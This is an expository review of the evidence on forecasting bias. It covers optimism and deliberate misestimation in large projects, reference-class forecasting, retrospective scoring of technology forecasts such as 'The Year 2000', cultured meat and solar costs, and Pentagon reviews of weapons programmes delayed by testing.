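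Incentives can also distort testing. GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1992), which drew on 15 years of reviews, argued that undue optimism is part of American weapons buying from the start. Military services, contractors and members of Congress all have reasons to want a programme to continue, and each can sincerely believe that it serves the country. GAO thought it unreasonable to expect a programme's sponsors to report realistic costs or test prototypes thoroughly when bad news could get the programme cancelled. If that is right, sponsors may put off tests that would reveal problems early. But GAO inferred these motives from what happened in programmes rather than measuring them.

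*On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article in the Texas National Security Review, combines both explanations. Programme managers compete for money, so they have reason to hide problems, but they may also believe their own optimistic reports. The article describes motivated reasoning as a habit in which people ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome evidence and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome evidence. It also points to a cultural cause, the American military's "can-do" attitude. Managers of the Army's Future Combat System, which was cancelled after at least $19 billion had been spent on it, felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated.

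The article's main examples, such as the Navy's abandoned electromagnetic rail gun, are mostly disappointments, so they can't show how often military forecasts are too optimistic. It also discusses GPS, which many people doubted in the 1970s but the American military now relies on heavily.

### Telling error from motive

A missed date alone rarely shows whether the forecaster was mistaken or dishonest. The consortium Toll Collect was due to start charging lorries on German motorways in 2003 but began in 2005. In a 2009 article, Flyvbjerg and colleagues say the developers had been too optimistic about the software, while some politicians and journalists wanted the consortium prosecuted for deceiving the government.

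The article suggests considering how easily forecasters can learn from their mistakes and whether they gain from a false forecast. Combining the two gives four cases.

| | Little to gain from a false forecast | Much to gain from a false forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent, clear feedback** | Weather forecasters: little bias | Makers of computer games: release dates they don't keep, announced to discourage people from buying rival games |
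| **Rare or unclear feedback** | Owners of small new firms: a third feel certain of success, though over 80% of such firms fail | Promoters of railways and of new kinds of chemical plant: both error and deception |

The best comparisons change one factor and hold the other fixed. Chemical companies build both ordinary plants and "pioneer" plants that use a new process. Their incentives are similar for each, but their forecasts are more accurate for the ordinary plants. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined 44 pioneer plants and found that construction had cost more than twice the initial estimates. A year after opening, about half of the plants were producing less than 75% of their intended output. This suggests that inexperience with a technology matters a great deal, although a manager may also need to oversell a new process more than a familiar one.

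Comparing rail with road projects isolates the effect of incentives less well, because planners build roads more often and so have more chances to learn. American rail projects compete for grants, while road money usually arrives by formula, so rail promoters gain more from a low estimate. In the 2002 data, costs exceeded estimates by 45% on average for rail and 20% for roads. In a separate study of 234 rail and road projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" appeared as a main cause of wrong traffic forecasts for a quarter of the rail projects and none of the road projects.

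Comparing an engineer's private forecast with the published one would give more direct evidence. If both are too early, the engineer was probably mistaken, but if only the published one is, someone changed it. The Sydney Opera House comes close to such a test. Its first budget was 7 million Australian dollars, and it opened ten years late at a cost of 102 million. The architect's son said that politicians had published a budget only an eighth of the real one. If he was right, the real budget was about 56 million. The understated budget would then explain most of the 1,400% overrun, but the building still cost nearly twice what its planners privately expected.

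Flyvbjerg's position has shifted. The 2002 paper rejected optimism as a primary cause of low estimates, while the 2009 article treats error and deception as complementary explanations. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* says that political bias probably dominates in big projects, though honest bias is likely to be present too. The distinction matters for improving schedules, because data on how long repairs usually take will help an engineer who has underestimated them but not one who left them out on purpose.

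### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating difficulties could be useful. In a 1967 book on 11 development projects, he argued that planners would never start many worthwhile projects if they knew how hard the work would be, but that once committed, they find solutions they hadn't thought themselves capable of. Hirschman called this the "hiding hand", because it hides the difficulties until it is too late to turn back.

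In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 large projects in 104 countries. If he was right about the typical project, unexpected benefits should outweigh unexpected costs. For the 327 projects with data on both, costs averaged 53% above forecast and benefits 11% below. Only 22% of these projects had benefit overruns larger than their cost overruns. One was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but produced 90% more benefits than planned.

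Critics replied that such figures miss a project's wider effects. One of them, Lavagnon Ika, asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects and found Hirschman's pattern four times as common as its opposite. Flyvbjerg (2018) pointed out in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* that the supervisors were rating projects from memory, and that Ika had counted four of the scale's seven points as success. Flyvbjerg also cited a review which found that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add only 10 to 20%. Measured costs and usage are better evidence than supervisors' recollections, so Hirschman was probably wrong about what typically happens.

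But a project can do worse than forecast and still be worth building. Suppose a railway is expected to cost £100 million and bring benefits of £300 million. If its costs are 53% higher and its benefits 11% lower, it still brings benefits of £267 million for £153 million. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's percentages therefore don't show how many of the projects were mistakes, or how many good ones an honest estimate would have stopped. The dispute also doesn't cast doubt on planners' optimism about costs, since Hirschman too believed that they underestimate difficulties.

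### Reference-class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to start from how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg developed this into a method called reference-class forecasting, which *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) sets out in three steps:

1. Find a group of similar past projects, the reference class.
2. Work out how their results were distributed, for example how far each ran over its schedule.
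3. Place the new project in that distribution and adjust its estimate.

Suppose a firm expects to develop a product in 12 months, and ten similar products ran over their schedules by 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 100 and 150%. The median overrun is 45%, so the firm has an even chance of finishing within 17.4 months. If it will accept only a 10% risk of being late, it should allow 24 months, because only one of the ten products ran over by more than 100%.

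Real adjustments can be just as large. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of a railway with an estimated cost of £4 billion. Its funders should add £1.6 billion if they accept a 50% risk of an overrun, and £2.7 billion if they accept only a 10% risk.

The method therefore suits problems found in testing. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, points out that past results already include the effects of risks that nobody had identified.

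Kahneman and Tversky's original version also uses the expert's own judgement, but weights it by how reliable it has proved. In their example, books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, and a publisher expects a new one to sell 12,000. The publisher correctly predicts which of two books will sell better in 80% of cases. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a reliability score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which gives a corrected forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If the score were zero, the best forecast would be the average. Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse works on the same principle.

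It is less clear how much the method improves accuracy. Kahneman and Tversky said in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that reference-class forecasting has proved more accurate than conventional methods, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. But the endorsement relied on a study by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, and Flyvbjerg is the method's main promoter. In Buehler's fourth study, using the past removed the students' bias but did not make their errors any smaller. Removing bias may be enough for a funder with hundreds of projects, which may need only the average to be right, but a firm with one product needs an accurate date for that product.

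The method also assumes that the new project will do no better or worse than earlier ones, as *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) notes, though planners can adjust for known differences. Somebody also has to choose the reference class. A broad class has more data but may include projects with little in common, and a promoter could pick a narrow one because its results look good.

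Better estimates don't make a project cheaper or remove the incentive to misreport, so Britain's Department for Transport combined the method with financial penalties. It required promoters to raise their cost estimates according to past overruns, and proposed that local authorities pay at least half of any later increase up to a set limit and all of any increase beyond it.

### One's own task and a whole field

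These experiments and records mostly concern people planning a particular piece of work, usually their own. Someone forecasting a whole field may have no similar past cases to ignore. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, where there is little or no record of similar cases. They thought planners of a new product could sometimes still compare percentage overruns across different technologies.

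A person who forecasts a field is also more like the outsiders in Buehler's fifth study, who were too pessimistic, than like the students. That result may not carry over either, because the outsiders paid attention to the students' past records, and the students happened to finish the tutorial earlier than those records implied. Buehler and colleagues expected outsiders to be too optimistic when people do worse than they have in the past. By the same reasoning, an outsider who expects a field to keep its past pace will be too pessimistic if progress speeds up and too optimistic if it slows down.

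## Old technology forecasts checked against what happened

People who forecast a whole field often publish their predictions, so researchers can check them later. The results depend heavily on how they score the forecasts. Some methods can hardly detect forecasts that were too pessimistic, while others leave out many that were too optimistic.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that a panel judged fewer than half of them to be good predictions that had come true in time.

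According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a panel of eight experts from industry and universities independently marked each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning their average mark was 2 or lower. The highest-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The lowest-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

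Most of the failed forecasts were too optimistic, because the innovations hadn't arrived by 2000. But under this kind of scoring, a forecast could almost never count as too pessimistic. An innovation that arrived in 1970 counted as a success, just like one that arrived in 1999, even if Kahn and Wiener had expected it to take 30 years. The panel's marks therefore can't show whether optimistic errors were more common than pessimistic ones.

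The results show that Kahn and Wiener were too confident. Failures alone would not show this, because anyone who gives each of 100 events a 60% chance should expect 40 of them not to happen. But Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts on the list. They also gave a second list of less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". At the upper end, that means odds of five to one, or a probability of 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given the innovations on the main list a higher chance than that, so at least 83 of the 100 should have come true. He admits that the book is ambiguous, because Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

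Some of the forecasts were hard to judge at all. The experts disagreed most about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50%. Albright suggested that these forecasts did better because the capabilities of computers were already rising steadily in 1967 and their costs were falling, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

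### Military technology in 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) reported much better results. They took 81 forecasts of ground warfare technology in 2020 from sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about collecting, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Computing and information technology therefore did best here too, which is relevant to whether AI will follow the general pattern.

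The standard for success was generous. A technology counted if any technologically advanced country had a system that had passed its tests, offered one for sale, or used one experimentally. Kott and Perconti deliberately didn't require success on real missions, because that depends on whether there is a war. The standard is sensible for planning research, but it leaves out the stage at which ordinary troops find the remaining problems. Many of the disappointments in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* are programmes that armed forces could not turn into usable weapons, and a forecast about such a technology could still score well under this standard.

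Like Albright's panel, the Army scientists gave a forecast full marks if the technology arrived early. Only a few forecasts could have failed by being too pessimistic, such as one that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. Kott and Perconti say the study's most serious limitation may be that it ignored technologies nobody predicted, since an army can suffer badly from a weapon it didn't expect.

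They again put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition, in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025). The loosest definition in their 2018 paper gives 89%, but it counts a forecast as correct if the technology is still a promising area of research. A forecast that a weapon would be ready by 2020 could therefore count as correct even if engineers were still working on it in 2040.

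### Errors measured in years

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared about 300 technology forecasts with when the predicted events happened. It found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when.

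Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was successful if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti note that 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, but only 14% of longer ones did.

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, enlarged the study in 2012. The team extracted 2,279 forecasts and verified 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, then commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins concluded that these too were equally likely to be early or late. This is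 probably the most direct evidence against the claim that forecasts tend to be optimistic.

Mullins's team took forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Year 2000*, two NASA reports and several United Nations studies. They found 761 forecasts specific enough to test and checked 435 of them against what happened, setting aside the rest for lack of time or reliable information. They then removed 12 forecasts with very large errors, leaving 423 for the statistical analysis.

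Of the 435 verified forecasts, 152, or 35%, came true within the 30% margin. A random guess would have had a 21% chance. The margin grows with the length of the forecast, so an event that Kahn and Wiener predicted in 1967 for 2000 could have happened nearly ten years late and still have counted as a success. This may be why forecasts of more than 20 years did about as well as ten-year forecasts, which could be wrong by only three years.

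Mullins also concluded that every forecasting method did better than guessing, but the statistical test couldn't show this. It checked only whether a method did significantly worse than a guess, so a method could pass without being any better. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 21% for a guess.

### The forecasts that drop out

Researchers can measure a forecast's error in years only if the predicted event happened. Of the 423 forecasts that Mullins analysed, only 236 had a date on which the event occurred. The conclusion that forecast dates are too early as often as too late therefore leaves out the other 187 (44%), including those whose events still hadn't happened when the researchers scored them.

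Counting only the inventions that have already arrived can make forecasts look too pessimistic. Suppose forecasters predict ten inventions for the year 2000, and four arrive in 1990 and six in 2030. A researcher who checks in 2018 can date only the first four, and finds that inventions come ten years sooner than forecast. But on average, the ten inventions arrive 14 years late.

The table below divides Mullins's forecasts by method. It leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

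| Basis of the forecast | Forecasts analysed | Within the margin | Events with a date | Average timing of those events | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 19 | 6.3 years early | 39 |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 64 | 0.8 years early | 64 |
| Models | 108 | 38% | 63 | 1.4 years early | 45 |
| Trends described in words | 36 | 42% | 25 | 0.4 years early | 11 |
| Numerical trends | 78 | 49% | 52 | 0.6 years late | 26 |

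Experts predicted many events that never happened. Of their 58 forecasts, nearly all from a survey that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, ten came true within the allowed margin of the predicted date, nine came true outside it, and 39 never came true. Even if all nine came early, far more events never happened than came early. Expert opinion still looks like the most pessimistic method, because the events that did happen came about six years sooner than predicted, and that figure leaves out the 39 that didn't.

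The same calculation for all the methods gives a less certain answer. Of the 236 events with dates, 84 happened outside the margin. Even if all 84 happened earlier than forecast, optimistic errors would outnumber them if at least 85 of the 187 undated forecasts (45%) were too optimistic. That is plausible, but nobody has published a count.

The 187 can't all be treated as optimistic. Only 128 of the 435 verified forecasts concerned technology, and most of the rest were about population, the economy, energy or natural resources. A forecast that overestimated a city's population, for example, was not too optimistic about a technology. Numerical forecasts can also miss in either direction. A forecast of 3.5% annual growth is wrong whether growth turns out to be 2% or 5%. When a forecast said that an existing condition would continue and it didn't, Mullins's team did not look for another date.

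The 12 forecasts that Mullins removed all had errors of more than 23 years. Nine of the events came early and three came late. Five of the events had already happened when the forecasts were made. The 1964 survey, for example, predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's team suspected that they had misunderstood some of these forecasts. If they had kept all 12, the average event would have come about 1.8 years early instead of one year early.

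The dates limit how late an event could appear. An event predicted in 1964 for the year 2000 could happen up to 36 years early, but as of 2018 it could be at most 18 years late. If it hadn't happened by then, it was left out of the analysis. Fye and colleagues' finding has the same weakness, because they also needed to know when an event happened to measure the error in years.

Scorers can also make forecasts look more optimistic than they were. Mullins treated "likely" and "probably" as "will", and Kott and Perconti rewrote cautious statements about what might be possible as plain predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten inventions a 70% chance of arriving by 2000, and seven do. The forecaster's probabilities matched the outcome, but a scorer who treats "70% likely" as "will" records three optimistic errors.

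For these reasons, Mullins's results don't show that technology forecasts are balanced, or how optimistic they are. *Futurism's Track Record*, an online post by someone who had tracked down many old predictions, suggests a pattern that would fit these results. In the author's view, futurists are fairly good at judging what will be technically possible but often expect it too soon, while educated people in general greatly underestimate what will be possible. The author presents this as an impression, not the result of a systematic survey.

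### Promises of cultured meat

Companies' predictions about their own products have been much more clearly too optimistic. Cultured meat is grown from animal cells, without raising an animal. In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan (2021) collected 273 public predictions about it, mostly from companies that hoped to sell it and a few researchers. By January 2022, the dates had passed for 90 predictions about when it would reach the market. Ten were correct, and the other 80 were all too optimistic.

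Forecasts for cultured meat have been too optimistic since at least 2006, when one scientist thought a processed product was possible within five years if funding was available. In February 2018, the head of the company Just said its first product would appear by the end of that year. In 2019, the company promised a chicken nugget in Asia by the end of the year. The first sale came in December 2020, at a private club in Singapore. Two nugget dishes cost about $17, and the company sold them at a loss.

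Some of the correct predictions were hardly forecasts. Three gave only a minimum number of years before a product would arrive, and another was a company's announcement about its own product in the week of the first sale.

Dullaghan warns that the collection is probably not representative. It also has the opposite problem to Mullins's, because early scoring catches the most optimistic predictions first. Someone scoring predictions in 2022 could already mark a promise for 2018 as wrong, but a forecast that a company would start selling in 2030 wasn't due yet. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because few people in the collection made cautious forecasts. Of the 113 predictions about reaching the market that were still open, only 18 were for dates more than five years ahead.

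The researcher Anders Sandberg suggested in a comment on these results that people who think a technology is impossible or very distant often don't bother to predict a date, or are too unsure to state one. But companies need to attract money, staff and press coverage, and a distant date doesn't help them do that. Published predictions may therefore be much more optimistic than average informed opinion. One former cultured meat scientist blamed the technical problems, saying they are much harder than most people know "(or would care to admit)". The pandemic may have delayed some products due in 2020 or 2021, but it can't explain the missed promises for 2018 and 2019.

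The people closest to a technology may be especially hopeful even when they aren't raising money. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasts in health technology, describes two large surveys of experts in Germany and Austria. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves slightly lower. This comparison doesn't show which group was right.

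Outsiders can instead be too pessimistic. Rethink Priorities, the research institute that published Dullaghan's collection, also forecast the progress of cultured meat in 2022. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* summarises the views of two later evaluators, an economist and a biologist, who thought the forecast was probably too pessimistic. They pointed out that it used few forecasters and contained an error in the units. The students' outside observers in Buehler's experiment were also too pessimistic, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

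### Energy costs that fell faster than expected

Forecasts of energy technology costs provide the clearest evidence against a general tendency to optimism. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams made these projections using computer models that combine the economy, energy and climate.

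| | Annual fall in cost | Total fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Most optimistic projections | less than 6% | less than 46% |
| What happened | 15% | 80% |

All 2,905 projections were too pessimistic. They came from only nine teams, so they amount to far fewer than 2,905 independent forecasts, but it is still striking that none came close. Modellers call these results "projections" rather than forecasts because each assumes particular policies. But Way and colleagues found that even the projections assuming the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation consistently put the cost of solar power too high. Some of these came from the International Energy Agency, which advises governments. The agency and the modelling teams had made the same mistake with wind power and batteries.

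Surveys of experts did no better. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Verdolini and colleagues compared experts' cost estimates for six energy technologies with forecasts based on past trends. They made the trend forecasts as if from various past years, and checked both kinds against costs in 2019. The trend forecasts were closer, and their ranges included the true cost much more often. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because new policies and social and market changes had transformed the energy industry.

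Forecasters have partly adjusted. Wind experts lowered their cost estimates after five years of falling prices, and *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* gives their new expectations for 2050. They were still very uncertain. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that they saw a 10% chance of costs falling by more than 54 to 64%, depending on the type of wind farm, but also thought costs might rise in the near term. *Clean technology cost projections*, a more recent collection of cost data, finds that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, also says that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions.

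These cases were unusually successful, however. Way and colleagues say that most technologies don't get steadily cheaper. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago. Capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Anyone who expected those costs to fall was too optimistic. Researchers have examined solar forecasts so closely partly because solar power did so well.

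The energy results don't contradict the record of railways and bridges that cost more than planned, because the cost of solar power is averaged over many installations rather than measured for a single project. It also reflects years of competition among panel manufacturers.

### Extending the cost curve

If official projections were too cautious, forecasters might have done better by simply continuing the past trend. There are two common ways to do this. One is a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by the same percentage every year. The other is Wright's law, in which costs fall by the same percentage every time the total number ever produced doubles:

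cost = a × (total production)^(−b)

The forecaster estimates the constants a and b from past data. If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8.

To test Wright's law, researchers applied it as if they were forecasting from various past years, with only the cost data available at the time. Way and colleagues report that this produced roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted. For solar power, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the ranges the method gave. Forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, were less accurate because the data covered a short period and were erratic.

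In the energy tests, Way and colleagues fitted the curve to past costs but then used the actual amount of each technology that people later installed, which a forecaster in 2010 wouldn't have known. The version based on Moore's law doesn't need this information, and it has been about as accurate in similar tests. At least one real forecast can also be checked. In 2010, researchers used Wright's law to predict the cost of solar power in 2020, and their prediction was far closer than any of the official projections that Way and colleagues examined.

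Extending a past trend removes much of the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* used solar costs from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the price of electricity from household panels. The forecast for 2020 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 it was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Electricity from coal cost about 5 cents at the time, which fell within both ranges, so the forecasts left it unclear whether solar power would be cheaper.

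The method also needs past data to draw a curve from. It could not have given a date for the first cultured meat, because there were no earlier sales.

### Why progress in existing products is easy to underestimate

A common explanation for pessimistic forecasts is that people underestimate how quickly things grow at a constant percentage rate, but this can't fully explain pessimistic forecasts of costs. If a product costs $100 and gets 15% cheaper each year, it will cost about $20 after ten years. Someone who instead subtracts $15 every year would expect it to be free within seven years, which is far too optimistic.

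For production, the mistake works in the other direction and makes forecasts too low. Energy from solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. At that rate, 100 units become about 3,800 after ten years, but someone who adds 44 units a year would expect only 540. Under Wright's law, a forecaster who underestimates production will also underestimate the fall in cost. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. If total production grows by 44% a year, it doubles more than five times in a decade and the cost falls by 69%. A forecaster who knows the 20% figure but expects total production to grow by 15% a year will predict a fall of only 36%.

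Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, which raises production and lowers the cost again. The official models included this effect, but their makers restricted it, many by assuming a minimum cost below which solar power could never fall. Real costs have repeatedly fallen below these minimums. Modellers added such restrictions because without them the models could switch to solar power faster than anyone could build it. But Way and colleagues point out that the restrictions always make clean technologies look more expensive and less widely used.

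A failed test also sets back an existing product less than a new one. If the first cultured nugget fails a test, there is nothing to sell until someone fixes it. If a solar company tests a cheaper coating and it peels off, the company loses money but can keep selling last year's panel. If a rival's improvement works, buyers can switch to it, so one success is enough for the industry to progress even if most companies' attempts fail.

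The companies' own schedules could therefore be too optimistic while forecasts for the whole industry are too pessimistic. An engineer who has seen many promising ideas fail might reasonably expect slow progress and overlook the fact that customers see only the ideas that worked. This is an inference from how the market works, and none of these studies tested it directly.

Incentives may add to the difference. A company with nothing on sale has to persuade investors that a product is coming soon. An official forecaster gains much less by promising cheap solar power, and a government that relied on such a promise could be short of electricity if it proved wrong.

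Some existing products improve slowly, and design seems to affect the rate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much builders must adapt it to each site, instead of guessing its future cost. Researchers then use the ratings and the records of similar technologies to estimate how fast its cost will fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal power plants, the estimated ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. The researchers made this check after the costs were known, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

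## What project records show about the testing stage

Forecasters who miss a date seldom publish a detailed account of why. American weapons programmes are better documented, because the office of the Pentagon's director of operational testing (DOT&E) follows the largest ones through their tests. Its three reviews of late programmes are the most direct evidence on whether problems found in testing make projects late.

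### Three reviews of late weapons programmes

The first review answered officials who complained that testing was slowing their programmes down. It covered 67 programmes that had run late, broken legal limits on cost growth, or both. *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* (2011), by Gilmore, the director at the time, reported that tests had revealed performance problems in 56 of the 67 (84%). Only eight had trouble conducting the tests, for example because a test range was unavailable. Operational tests added an average of only 0.65% to the cost of 78 recent programmes.

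DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) extended the review to 115 programmes that were delayed by between six months and 15 years. Most were delayed for more than one reason, so the figures below add up to more than 115.

| Cause of delay | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Problems found in developmental tests only | 38 |
| Problems found in operational tests only | 17 |
| Problems found in both | 32 |
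| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 |
| Trouble conducting the tests | 26 |

Tests therefore revealed problems in 87 programmes, or 76%. In 49 of them, some problems appeared in operational tests, when ordinary troops tried the weapon. If managers had allowed time for repairs after the developmental tests but not after the operational ones, all 49 programmes could still have been late.

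The third review, DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), updated the list to 2017. Tests had revealed problems in 31 of the 39 Army programmes on the list. For seven of those 31, DOT&E recorded no other kind of cause of delay.

One of the seven was Spider, a system of networked anti-personnel mines. In January 2005, the Army planned a limited test with soldiers, then a full operational test, then full production. In the end, Spider needed six tests. DOT&E judged whether Spider could do its job in combat ("effective") and whether troops could keep it working and use it in the field ("suitable").

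| Test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| September 2005 | Effective with limitations, not suitable |
| April 2007 | Effective with limitations, not suitable |
| March 2009 | Not effective, not suitable |
| May 2010 | Effective, not suitable |
| June 2011 | Suitability improved |
| November 2012 | Effective and suitable |

The developmental tests had mainly covered Spider's technical requirements and did little to check whether soldiers could operate it. They couldn't, partly because the control software was too complicated. The Army improved the software and the training, and Spider passed its last test, but full production was seven years late. Nobody could have predicted in 2005 every step that would confuse a soldier, but the Army could have expected some confusion and asked a few soldiers to try the software before the first formal test.

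The Marine Corps' Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, which was meant to carry troops from ship to shore, is the clearest example of a schedule with no time for repairs. The programme originally allowed about three years for development, which according to DOT&E was too short to test the vehicle, study the results, fix the problems and test it again. Although the programme had won two awards for good management in 1998, its planners added a year to the schedule in 2002, another in 2003 and two more in 2005. A trial in 2006 showed that the vehicle needed a major redesign, which added nearly five years and more than $1 billion. The defence secretary cancelled the programme in 2011 because it cost too much.

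Four extra years did not save that vehicle, which fits GAO's view that tests often reveal that a plan was unrealistic from the start. The Precision Guidance Kit, a fuze that uses GPS to steer artillery shells, did succeed with more time. Its 2007 schedule allowed 18 months for development, which the official in charge of approving it acknowledged was "aggressive". In tests in 2009 and 2010, the fuze was 63% reliable, but the plan called for 87% by that stage. After engineers changed the design, it passed its operational test in 2015 and entered full production a year later, more than five years behind schedule.

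Fixing one fault often just lets a team find the next. THAAD, a system for shooting down ballistic missiles, failed six interception tests in a row, each for a different reason. The causes included a contaminated battery, a connector that didn't detach when the booster separated, and a software error. Flight tests then stopped for five years while engineers redesigned the interceptor.

Early tests can also make a product look more finished than it is. The Navy wanted its Remote Minehunting System to run for 150 hours between serious failures, and later halved the target to 75 hours for the main components. In trials with a ship in 2015, the system ran for less than 20 hours between failures. The Navy concluded that measurements from shore-based tests had given it "a false sense" of the vehicle's maturity, and cancelled the programme.

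### How much the reviews prove

All three reviews selected programmes that had already gone wrong. For the 2014 review, DOT&E started with the 320 programmes it was overseeing and kept those that were at least six months late and had a full-production decision dated after 2000. It didn't examine how often tests revealed problems in programmes that finished on time. If tests also revealed problems in about 76% of those, finding a problem would not help predict which programmes would be late.

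A sample of late programmes can't show how many planners allowed time for repairs, which matters especially for the claim that they leave none. Suppose two programmes each discover a fault that takes eight months to fix, and only one has eight spare months in its schedule. That one can still finish on time and stay out of the sample, while the other runs late and enters it.

DOT&E also did not estimate how many months of delay each cause added. A programme that lost two months to a faulty radio and four years to budget cuts would count the same as one that lost four years to the radio. Of the 31 Army programmes with problems found in tests, 24 were also delayed by another kind of cause, most often funding, scheduling or management.

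Operational tests sometimes confirmed a weakness that a programme's managers already knew about from developmental tests. The Marines' V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, was supposed to run for more than 1.4 hours between failures. It achieved 0.4 hours at best in developmental tests, went on to operational testing anyway, and achieved 0.5 to 0.7 hours there.

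DOT&E was also defending its own work. Inside Defense, a trade publication, noted that the 2014 findings could help the office's supporters in Congress in an expected contest over its independence. The office had to judge what caused each delay, and it changed at least one of those judgements. In 2011, Gilmore said that only one programme, an Army command system called FBCB2, had been delayed solely by its test. The unit due to test it had been deployed. By 2014, DOT&E was saying that every programme with trouble conducting tests also had another cause of delay. Its 2017 table lists a manufacturing or software problem for FBCB2 as well.

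Other investigators broadly agreed with DOT&E that testing itself causes little delay. The Pentagon's head of weapons buying commissioned a separate study in response to the same complaints, and it found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned costs or delays. For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), GAO asked the armed services which programmes had had serious disputes with DOT&E. Officials had every reason to mention such disputes, but they named only 42 of the 454 programmes the office had overseen in five years. GAO examined ten of the 42 closely and found that DOT&E had raised valid concerns in all ten, and that the disputes had considerably affected cost or schedule in only three.

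The study for the head of weapons buying also concluded that programmes "lack the budgetary and contract flexibility necessary to accommodate discovery", which is close to the claim that planners schedule tests but forget to allow for repairs. This conclusion came from interviews with senior officials, so it is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

A 2020 GAO comparison of weapon programmes avoids part of the sampling problem because it includes both programmes that tested a complete prototype before settling the design and programmes that didn't. Schedule growth was 13.3% for those that did and 43.2% for the others. Early tests probably help, since engineers can change a drawing more easily than a finished vehicle. But simple weapons are also easier to prototype, so some of the difference may be because programmes with simpler weapons were more likely to test early.

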